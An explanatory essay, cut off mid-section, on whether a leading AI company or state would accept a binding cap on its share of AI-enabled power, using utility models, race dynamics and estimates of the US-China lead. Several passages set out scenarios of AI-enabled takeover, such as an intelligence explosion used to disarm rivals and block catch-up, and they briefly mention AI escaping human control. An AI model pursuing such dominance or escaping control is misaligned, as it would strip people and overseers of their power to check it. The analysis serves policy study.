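# Why a leading AI developer or state would accept a binding cap on its own power

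## What a cap on the leader's power would be

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. If one company or government had such systems well before anyone else, it might gain more power than any rival could check. A cap is an agreed limit on the share of AI-enabled power that any one actor may hold. Most proposals for dealing with this risk instead restrict what developers may build, or how fast they may build it.

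The leader is the company or state with the most capable AI at a given time. Its consent to a cap matters most, but it also has the most to give up. Its rivals, the companies or states close behind it, have clear reasons to want it capped, but it is much harder to see why the leader would agree. Even if it did, it might not keep its word later, when it has more power and fewer people can object.

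### The ceiling, and what makes it binding

AI-enabled power is a loose notion. It takes in the wealth, weapons, computing hardware and political influence that an actor gets from its AI. What matters for a cap is that the ceiling applies to a share, so it restricts nobody's growth as such. Suppose two states agree that neither may own more than 60% of the computing power they have between them. Both can double their stock every year and stay within the agreement, so long as neither outgrows the other by too much. (Computing power is easy to count and a rough proxy for what people fear. Military and economic strength are closer to the mark and harder to measure.)

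A fuller version appears in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States and China would agree on a fixed division of future resources before either knows which of them would otherwise dominate, and they would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the split. Each country might still end up enormously richer than it is today, but it would give up its chance of taking everything.

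A cap is binding, whatever its legal form, if the leader could not abandon it later or would lose a lot by doing so. An informal arrangement that lets each side disable the other's data centres might therefore be binding, while a ratified treaty that any party can leave without penalty is not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest's study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, distinguishes measures that penalise breaking a promise from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared act very difficult or impossible. A penalty has to be large compared with what the leader would gain by breaking the promise, and in this case the gain could be very large.

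A binding cap restricts the leader's options. A commitment to the cap is credible if others have good reason to expect the leader to keep it when the time comes. Game theorists use a stricter test, under which keeping the promise must be the rational choice for the promiser at that later moment. Patell and Guest point out that real governments may believe a promise that fails this test. A cap can also be binding without being credible. For example, a state might build a system that cripples its own forces if it ever exceeds its share, but this would not reassure rivals who cannot inspect the system.

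### Pauses, slowdowns and promises of good conduct

A cap on the leader's power and other kinds of limit on AI restrict different things. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same people tend to favour several of them and partly because one agreement could contain them all.

A pause restricts what anyone may build. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Treaty members could own or operate the chips that might lead to superintelligence only under international supervision, and non-members would get none. Someone could want a pause like this for the same reason as a cap, because it would close off the most direct route to dominance. But its purpose is to keep a dangerous technology from existing. A country that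 owned most of the permitted, supervised AI would not defeat that purpose, though it might well exceed a cap.

A slowdown restricts how fast developers advance. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on September 12, 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. If every developer halves its pace, the leader keeps the same lead in capability, and rivals who were seven months behind are now fourteen months behind. If only the leader slows down, rivals catch up and may pass it. If one does, there is no cap on the power that new leader can hold.

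A promise of good conduct restricts how a leader uses its power but leaves the power itself intact. Patell and Guest give the example of a public vow by the US government to use powerful AI, if it obtains it, only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. The vow is meant for a situation in which the United States could easily destroy its adversaries as independent states but chooses not to. Patell and Guest distinguish this strategy from deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities, which is much closer to a cap. Similarly, if an army is able to cross a border but promises not to, the neighbouring countries have to trust its generals for as long as the army exists. They would not need that trust if the army were too small to cross.

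A cap still requires some trust, because a leader can break it by growing past it. Forethought warns that the technologies an actor would need for a breakaway could be fairly easy to amass in secret. The advantage of a cap over a promise of good conduct is that a breach comes earlier, while rivals can still respond if they notice in time. By the time a leader breaks such a promise, it may already be dominant.

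### Decisive strategic advantage

A cap is meant to remove the danger of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep that position. A temporary lead does not qualify. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, and even before then the United States did not get its way everywhere.

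Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a lead in AI might do better than that. Some project is first to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Assuming the project can make its AI do what it wants, it also decides whose instructions the AI follows, and the natural choice is its own governing board. The project then sets its AI to work on AI research. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI, in what is called an intelligence explosion, and the project reaches superintelligence while others are still far behind. It could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep anyone else from catching up. The project could still choose to hand power back to others at that point, but nobody could make it do so.

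Forethought says this is speculative. Much depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. If a project has to keep buying chips from another country, for instance, that country has some influence over what the project does. But the first part of the feedback loop already exists. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributions to the company's own codebase. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI help as without it. Writing code faster is not the same as making discoveries faster, but a company whose AI speeds up its work on AI could turn a small lead into a larger one.

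AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a standard reply. According to that reply, technological progress is mostly continuous, ideas spread by trade and theft, no single project can out-invent the rest of the world, and rivals only slightly behind can always band together against the leader. This describes the Industrial Revolution fairly well, but whether it applies to AI depends on how much progress separates the leader from those rivals. If progress speeds up tenfold while the gap stays at seven months, the leader is ahead by as much progress as used to take nearly six years. If rivals speed up too and the gap shrinks to a few weeks, the reply still holds.

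A rival that matched the leader's models might still not catch up economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes convergence in what models can do from convergence in the economic results that countries get from them, and the first does not guarantee the second. Many people overlooked this difference in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek appeared to catch up with the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and they concluded that AI leads shrink on their own.

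Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle for a would-be hegemon. A leader that wants to dictate terms to a nuclear power must first reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can bear. Patell and Guest, drawing on several recent analyses, think this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, and that it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about the more dramatic scenarios. But it weakens the case for a cap less than one might expect, because governments act on what they fear a rival could do. Even a lead that would never have become decisive can frighten other states into dangerous steps.

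### When the leader is a company and when it is a state

Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government, because a company is subject to a government. That government starts out with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control once the company is plainly becoming too strong, though threatening to do so would often be enough.

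A government can also cap a company's power by ordinary law, and some companies say they want more regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and should require testing for certain risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A cap on anyone's share of power is less open to that suspicion than most rules, because it restricts the leading firm first, whereas a costly safety test may burden small firms most.

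States have no such authority above them. Other states restrain a leading state because they can threaten war or withhold essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain, which might force it to share its models. Forethought adds that a coalition of governments would be harder to check than a single one, because it would have more hard power, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

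The cases of the company and the state overlap, though. The US government already buys AI from the leading companies. Patell and Guest cite military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign observers may assume closer ties than exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the game of Go, Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power. So a cap that bound only the companies would do little to reassure Beijing, since Washington could take over a capped company and use its systems without any cap. A cap on a state has to cover the companies that the state could commandeer. Within a country, the government that enforces a cap on a company is also the most likely to end up with that company's power.

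### The position in December 2026

The leading AI companies are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three at the frontier, compared with dozens of strong developers in China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. None of these companies is under a binding cap, and neither is any state. American oversight of the most advanced models falls far short of a binding cap. The federal framework for reviewing them is voluntary, and in September a coalition of advocates was still asking President Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

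Anyone who wants a cap has to explain why the leader would agree to it while still ahead, and why others would believe that the leader will stick to it. Making the cap harder to escape would reassure others more, but it would also make a cautious leader more reluctant to accept it.

A leader has the strongest reasons to agree to a cap while it is ahead but not yet sure to win. As long as two powers are unsure which of them will dominate, a fixed division of resources spares each the risk of ending up with almost nothing. Forethought argues that the joint gain from such a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear, until one side is so far ahead that it has little reason to negotiate. Some reasons could last longer, since a state that is confident of winning eventually may still fear an attack before then. But confidence also makes an earlier agreement less reliable, because a power that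 believes it could take most of the resources by breaking the deal has a strong motive to break it.

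## When a guaranteed share is worth more than a chance at dominance

Suppose a leader thinks that refusing every limit gives it a 90% chance of becoming dominant and holding nearly all future resources. Its rival proposes a deal that would guarantee the leader 60% of all future resources but never more. Refusing would bring the leader more on average, but it would also carry a 10% chance of losing nearly everything. A leader that cares enough about avoiding that loss should take the deal.

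### The leader's calculation

Economists measure how much an actor values an outcome with a number they call utility, written u. If p is the leader's chance of winning and s is the share that the cap would leave it, the leader should accept when

u(s) ≥ p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose)

The left-hand side is the value of the deal, assuming both parties keep it. The right-hand side is the value of the gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The leader also needs its rival to accept a cap, because a 60% ceiling on the leader only limits its share. The leader is guaranteed 60% if its only rival is capped at 40%.

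The formula can favour a deal because of diminishing returns, which means that each extra unit of something is worth less to its owner than the unit before. An appendix to Forethought's paper on early agreements gives a simple example. Two parties each have a utility equal to the square root of their resources, so 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give a utility of 5. A coin toss will give one party 100 units and the other 25. For each party, the gamble has an expected utility of 7.5, the same as a guaranteed 56.25 units. Economists call that guaranteed amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble's average payout is 62.5 units, so each party would give up as much as 6.25 units to avoid the risk. As in mutual insurance, they can avoid it without lowering their average payout, by agreeing to split the 125 units evenly however the coin lands.

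### Forethought's model of two great powers

Forethought applies this to the United States and China, assuming that each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether it is from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

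On this scale winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p), which is 100 units at even odds. A power with an even chance of owning almost everything would therefore swap that chance for a guaranteed 1% of the total. That 1% is ten times what the power has now, while the gamble carries an even chance of leaving it with a tenth of what it has now.

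| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

The surplus is what remains of the total once each side has its minimum, and it is the most the two sides together would spend to get a deal. At 90%, they could spend over half of everything they will ever own on inspectors and enforcement, and both would still be slightly better off than without a deal.

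An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. The leader's gamble is worth more than that once p exceeds about 0.925, so the leader then refuses an equal split. It accepts a 60% cap on its share until p reaches about 0.94. Above that, the minimum share it will accept rises quickly, by 28 percentage points as p goes from 0.95 to 0.99.

In the model, some acceptable deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but when the leader is almost sure to win, that deal may not limit its power much. A power with 91% of all resources would probably have a decisive strategic advantage anyway. The rival would still sign, since a promise of 9% is far better than a 1% chance of winning, but it would then depend on the leader's goodwill to collect its share. Only lower caps would protect the rival, and a confident leader would reject those first.

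### What the loser keeps

These results depend heavily on how much the loser keeps. Suppose the loser keeps 1,000 units instead of 1, and the two sides still have 10,000 to divide. Losing now has a utility of 3, so the leader risks much less by racing. It refuses an even split once p exceeds about 0.70, and when p is 0.90 it accepts no less than 79% of the total. With logarithmic utility, only the ratio between winning and losing matters. The leader's smallest acceptable share is (lose/win) raised to the power (1 − p), so the cap has to be higher when the loser keeps more.

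Models differ in how bad losing would be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the payoff of the second country to reach AGI at roughly zero. In the game from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W can be anything from 0 to 1.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives one reason W might be small. A rich enough state could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its GDP, so even a slightly generous winner might leave the losers better off than they are now. A leader that expected this of its rival would have little to insure against by accepting a cap. But Washington and Beijing are unlikely to count on such generosity from each other. Their distrust strengthens the case for a cap, though it also makes each side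 doubt that the other would keep to it.

The assumption that value is logarithmic matters just as much. If the leader instead values resources at their square root, as in the coin-toss example, its returns diminish more slowly. With the original payoffs of 10,000 and 1, it then refuses an even split if its chance of winning is above about 70%, and at a 90% chance it wants at least 81% of the resources. No state has ever had to choose between a thousandfold gain and near-total loss, so past behaviour can't show which curve is more accurate.

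If returns do not diminish, an actor's utility is linear, meaning that each unit is worth the same to it however many it already has. A leader with linear utility and a 90% chance of winning would accept no less than 90% of the total, and a rival with linear utility would accept no less than the other 10%. A deal would give each only what it would get on average from racing, so neither would gain. If only the leader has linear utility, a deal can still benefit both. The more cautious rival would trade its 10% chance of winning everything for a guaranteed share well below 10%, and the leader would in effect be selling it insurance. But the leader would still want a cap of at least 90%, which would hardly restrain it.

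### When racing can destroy the prize

A linear leader has a better reason to accept a cap if racing could destroy the prize. Let d be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and suppose a deal removes that chance. If the leader refuses the deal, its average share is p(1 − d), because it has to win and the prize has to survive. At p = 0.9 and d = 0.2 that is 72%, so the leader accepts any cap above 72%, rather than the 90% it would hold out for if there were no risk of catastrophe. The same risk lowers the rival's average share from 10% to 8%. Together the two shares come to 80% of the total, and the remaining 20% is the surplus, which in the linear case always equals d.

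Diminishing returns make the effect much larger. Suppose a catastrophe is exactly as bad for the leader as losing the race. A leader with logarithmic utility facing the same odds would then settle for under 8% of the total, compared with 40% when racing is safe. Once d passes about 7.5%, even a leader certain to win would prefer a guaranteed half of the total to racing.

A catastrophe might also be worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows the cost of losing control of AI to exceed the value of winning. Even if the two are only equal, the linear leader's minimum drops from 72% to 52%.

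Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard loss of control as the new danger in an AI race, alongside the older dangers of war and of being overtaken. Racing leads developers to cut corners on safety and governments to let them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a larger prize comes with a larger d. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If this is right, a leader cannot consistently expect both an enormous prize and a safe race. The same paper warns that even a superintelligence under perfect control could concentrate enough power to destroy liberal democracy. A democracy that entered the race to protect its institutions would then have to value winning at less than the full 10,000 units.

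A cap does not remove all of this risk, however, because AI within the limit could still escape control. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a race and 10% without one. A cap that ends the race but does nothing else for safety lowers the linear leader's minimum share to 80%, rather than the 72% it would accept if the cap removed all the risk. If the two sides keep racing to fill their shares under the cap, the minimum stays at 90%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a reason to accept a cap that comes with safety measures or removes the reason to hurry.

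Tan's model suggests that a cap might do the second of these. It also shows why fear of catastrophe does little to restrain a leader acting alone. If the leader waits, its rival deploys AGI, and the leader faces the same catastrophe without a chance at the prize. The harm from catastrophe counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it doesn't affect the leader's choice, however large it is. Tan finds that players then deploy even when their expected payoff is negative. One remedy he derives is prize-sharing, under which the winner owes part of its gains to the others, making it less urgent to come first. A cap on both sides does much the same, because the runner-up keeps a guaranteed share.

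Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep racing by default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, consider the moment before a race, when both sides can still choose whether to enter it. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of moving first. A binding deal would restore that earlier choice by giving the leader an option in which nobody races.

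### Whether states and companies are this cautious

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Quote of the week* (2014), gives the standard argument that people and states are risk-averse. People do not usually stake all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state does not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Both are fair bets, so an actor who valued each additional unit equally would be indifferent to them. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

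That is persuasive about typical people, but less so about the people who run leading AI companies. Most of them reached their position by making very large bets that paid off, and a more cautious person probably wouldn't have got there. States have gambled too. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 with little hope of winning a long war, though they also expected peace to ruin them slowly, so they weren't giving up a good alternative.

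Companies seem less likely than states to want this kind of insurance. A company that comes second can still sell its products, or sell itself, while a state that comes second may lose its independence. A company's shareholders can also buy shares in its competitors. An investor who owns part of every leading lab hardly cares which one wins, so they would not give up much to protect any one of them. But they would still lose from a race that ruined every lab, so companies may give more weight to the catastrophe term than to the fear of coming second.

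Politicians' statements fit the model in an awkward way. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If that is true, the gap between winning and losing is vast, and a cautious power ought to be keen to share. But they also quote his assurance that the United States is ahead of everyone and will stay there. A leader that believes both will refuse any cap low enough to matter, because it thinks losing would be terrible and does not expect to lose. (Rendall and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees an American win.)

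### Drexler's argument from abundance

A leader might also care less about taking everything if there were far more to go round. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk by the engineer Eric Drexler, starts with two parties that split one unit of resources equally. If the total grows by 50% and one party grabs 90% of it, the other drops from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same grab leaves the other with 100 units, two hundred times what it had. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains hugely "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that helps someone and hurts nobody a "Pareto improvement".

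Drexler adds that greed is risky because others resist it. Suppose two parties start with equal holdings and have logarithmic utility, and one considers trying to take 90% of the total. If it fails, it keeps only what it started with. After a thousandfold expansion, an even split would multiply its holdings by 1,000 and a successful grab would multiply them by 1,800, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. If the total grows by just 50%, that threshold rises to about 59%.

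So in this calculation, abundance weakens the motive to grab only because a failed grab would forfeit so much. Moving from half of the total to 90% of it adds exactly as much logarithmic utility in a rich world as in a poor one. In a 2024 essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that logarithms understate how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be eager to reach $200,000, but would care much less whether a windfall raised that income to $100 million or to $200 million, even though the larger sum is double the smaller in both cases. If leaders think about national power in this way, they would lose very little by accepting a moderate cap.

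But leaders would have to foresee the abundance and treat the choice as a single decision. Drexler concedes that a series of small decisions is different. A government that looks ahead only as far as the next 50% of growth would be tempted to try for dominance each time, even if the steps compound to a thousandfold. The argument also holds only if the losers miss out on the growth. If the losing side would also grow a thousandfold, the ratio between winning and losing stays the same, and so does the cap that a leader with logarithmic utility would accept.

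### Aims that more resources do not satisfy

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that abundance may not make people generous, because some aims never run out of uses for resources, and the same argument applies to caps. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies the way others collect coins. An ideological movement might want as much of the universe as possible to live by its doctrine. Even ordinary tastes could become harder to satisfy. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, notes that returns may diminish more slowly if resources can one day buy extra time to live, not just entertainment that nobody has time for.

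Abundance could have the opposite effect to the one Drexler hopes for. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, very rich actors would quickly satisfy the wants that have limits, and their linear aims would decide how they spent the rest. That seems right about spending but less clearly right about gambling on dominance, because a leader that loses the race may lose its safety and comfort as well as its galaxies. A leader with both kinds of aim might still accept a cap, but it would insist on a higher one than Forethought's model implies. How high would depend on the weight it gives to each kind of aim.

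If both powers care only about being first, one can gain only what the other loses, so there is no surplus to share, however rich they both become. A 60% ceiling might suit the leader well, since it would be certain to stay first, but it would give its rival nothing it wanted. Agreement is much more likely if only the leader cares about rank and the rival mainly wants to be secure and rich. Drexler imagines a similar outcome, in which billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He also admits that abundance does not remove a desire for power over others.

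Security may be the hardest of these aims to satisfy with a share, because what one side holds can threaten the other. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. It also argues that democracies need a healthy lead as a margin for error during a very dangerous period, and that only American leadership could produce a workable non-proliferation regime. Someone who accepts this will value a guaranteed 50% share far less than half as much as winning, and may think it little better than defeat.

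Whether a cap can satisfy two powers that fear each other depends on how large a share each needs to be safe. No division works if each needs 60%, but many work if 30% is enough to defend against the other 70%. The leader can then give up a good deal and still be safe. Drexler asserts that defence can be made stable even between very unequal powers, but he leaves the proof to later work. Nuclear deterrence offers some support, since for decades China deterred states with much larger arsenals using a few hundred warheads. An AI system that could find and destroy those warheads would raise the share that each side needs.

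## Not knowing how large or how useful the lead is

A leader's willingness to accept a cap depends heavily on p, its chance of becoming dominant without a deal. No leader knows p. To estimate it, a leader would have to judge how far ahead it is and whether a lead in AI can make anyone dominant at all.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines more than fifty tests into one score for each model. Using these data, Globaia counts 12 times that the record has passed from one company to another since OpenAI's GPT-4 held it in March 2023, or roughly once every three or four months. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 154, 152 and 150. Epoch AI's margins of error for the three overlapped, so it wasn't clear which company was ahead.

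Estimates of the American lead over China vary. In Epoch AI's data, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI fixed its set in advance and included some tests that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them.

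Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), concluded that the gap "has effectively closed", and MeriTalk reports that the index put it at 2.7% in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Percentages like these can make a lead look small, because models that are months apart get similar scores on easy tests. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 96% to 90% on a set of science questions, but by 78% to 44% on a test of rewriting software in another programming language.

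The gap also differs from field to field. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had nearly erased the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found it well below the best models at hacking, which matters more for national power than front-end coding. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was instead reporting, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips.

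These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released. A company may be holding back a stronger one, and its rivals can only guess how strong. Copying also makes the lead harder to measure. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do on its own from what it gets out of the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends mostly on copying and the United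 States can stop it, the American lead is larger than it looks. If the United States can't stop it, China will copy future gains too, and the theft of one top model could erase the lead overnight.

Even without stealing anything, an actor with enough hardware can stay fairly close to the leader. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. According to UK AI Security Institute figures in Import AI (2026), the gap in hacking ability is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

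Governments have misjudged leads before. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40, learned that the Soviets had 4. It had also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until Sputnik went up in 1957.

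### Whether a lead in AI brings dominance

A lead that compounds through automated AI research might still not bring dominance, because nuclear retaliation or bottlenecks such as chips and factories could prevent it.

So far, leads show little sign of compounding. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, yet the top companies keep overtaking each other. But this is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because leads are claimed to start growing when AI does nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try. Forethought, which takes an explosion seriously, also lists a future in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up and AI changes the wider world slowly.

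Patell and Guest think an initial American lead might compound, but they also cite a forthcoming analysis in which Coates judges a decisive strategic advantage unlikely for technical reasons. Rival governments might also expect any such advantage to be temporary. These are good reasons to doubt that a leader could subdue China or Russia. They are less reassuring for everyone else, because nuclear weapons mainly protect the countries that have them and their allies. A leader that did not dare threaten China could still dominate much of the world, and a company's commercial rivals have no nuclear weapons.

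The effect of this doubt on a cap depends on what happens if dominance is impossible. Suppose the leader and its rival would then each end up with half of all resources, with or without a deal. Agreeing to an even split matters only if dominance is possible, so the leader should decide as if it is, and the doubt doesn't change the odds at which it would refuse the split.

But doubt that dominance is possible greatly reduces what the leader would give up for a deal. Take a leader with logarithmic utility that would have a 90% chance of winning if dominance were possible. If it is sure that dominance is possible, it would give up to 20% of its half to get the deal. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that dominance is possible, it would give up about 2%, and letting foreign inspectors into its data centres might be a bigger sacrifice than that. A sceptical leader may also expect to hold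 70% of all resources without dominating anyone, so a 60% cap would leave it worse off in the outcome it thinks most likely.

Doubt about the technology can restrain a leader more directly. In the game from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a frontrunner confident of the outcome may choose to race, but uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can leave neither player sure to win.

### The veil of uncertainty

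People who don't know how they will fare under a rule have a reason to make it fair. The economist John Harsanyi formalised this idea in 1955. As Forethought summarises his result, people who maximise expected utility and don't know which position in society they will occupy would all choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that people behind such a "veil of ignorance" would be more cautious and make the worst position as good as possible.

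Two powers with no idea which of them would dominate should agree on an even split, so long as each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. This holds whether they follow Rawls and look only at the worst outcome or weigh outcomes by their probability. The two standards lead to different choices once the powers know their odds. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would still accept an even split if it followed Rawls, but would refuse if it weighed outcomes by their probability.

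In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that real people who know exactly who they are can still agree on a constitution, because it will govern a long series of decisions that nobody can foresee. Someone who expects to be in the majority on some of those decisions and in the minority on others has a reason to want rules that treat both sides tolerably.

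A leading AI company can't be sure it will keep its lead. A cap on every company's share would restrain it today, but would protect it if it fell to second place four months later. The United States and China are less uncertain about which of them will lead, because every record-holding model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Washington can reasonably expect a cap to restrain the United States first.

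Forethought calls this a partial veil. Each power knows which one it is and has some idea of its chances. As they learn more, the terms of a deal depend less on what would benefit both and more on what each could get without a deal. A leader with a 90% chance of winning may still sign, but it will use those odds to demand more than half.

The longer an agreement lasts, the less the parties can predict whom it will favor. That can make it easier to agree on fair terms, but it can also deter parties that don't know what they are giving up. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks the review arguably made the treaty feasible. But if a cap had a similar review, whoever was stronger at that point could demand better terms, and both sides might race to be stronger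 by then.

### The argument for signing early

Forethought argues that two powers should sign as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead. It assumes that both have the same information and update their beliefs rationally. The leader's chance of winning is then a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its future value is its current value. A leader that gives itself an 80% chance cannot expect next year's news to raise that to 90% on average, because it should then put its chance at 90% already.

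The other premise concerns the surplus from a deal. In Forethought's model of two great powers, with 10,000 units at stake, it is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

This function is concave, so its graph bends downwards everywhere. If p is as likely to rise by some amount as to fall by it, the loss of surplus in one case is larger than the gain in the other. Since p has no expected drift, the expected surplus can only shrink with time. (Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality.)

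For example, suppose the leader's chance is 80% today and next year's news will move it to 70% or 90% with equal probability. Whenever the two sides sign, each gets its minimum share plus half the surplus.

| Leader's chance when they sign | Surplus | Leader's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (today) | 84.1% | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 70% (next year, bad news for the leader) | 93.5% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
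| 90% (next year, good news for the leader) | 60.2% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Average if they wait | 76.8% | 61.5% | 38.5% |

Waiting lowers the expected surplus from a deal but raises the leader's expected share, because good news about the lead would raise the minimum the leader would accept far more than bad news would lower it. This gives the leader a reason to delay, while its rival wants to sign now.

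Forethought's answer is that the rival can give the leader part of the surplus that delay would destroy in return for signing early. That works in this example, but only barely. A leader with logarithmic utility would accept 60.9% today instead of gambling on 53.1% or 69.9% next year, and the rival would concede up to 62.4% to avoid its own side of the gamble. That leaves about 1.5% of the total to bargain over, although the expected surplus falls by more than 7%. The fall in surplus overstates what the two powers lose by waiting, because they would still divide the whole total if they signed next year. Signing today only spares them the uncertainty about their terms. They would gain much more from it if waiting might mean no deal at all, for instance because one of them wins before the talks finish.

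### What racers know about each other

Each side knows more about its own AI than about its rival's. Game theorists have modelled technology races with different amounts of information, but mostly to study how much safety the racers sacrifice, not whether they sign a deal.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

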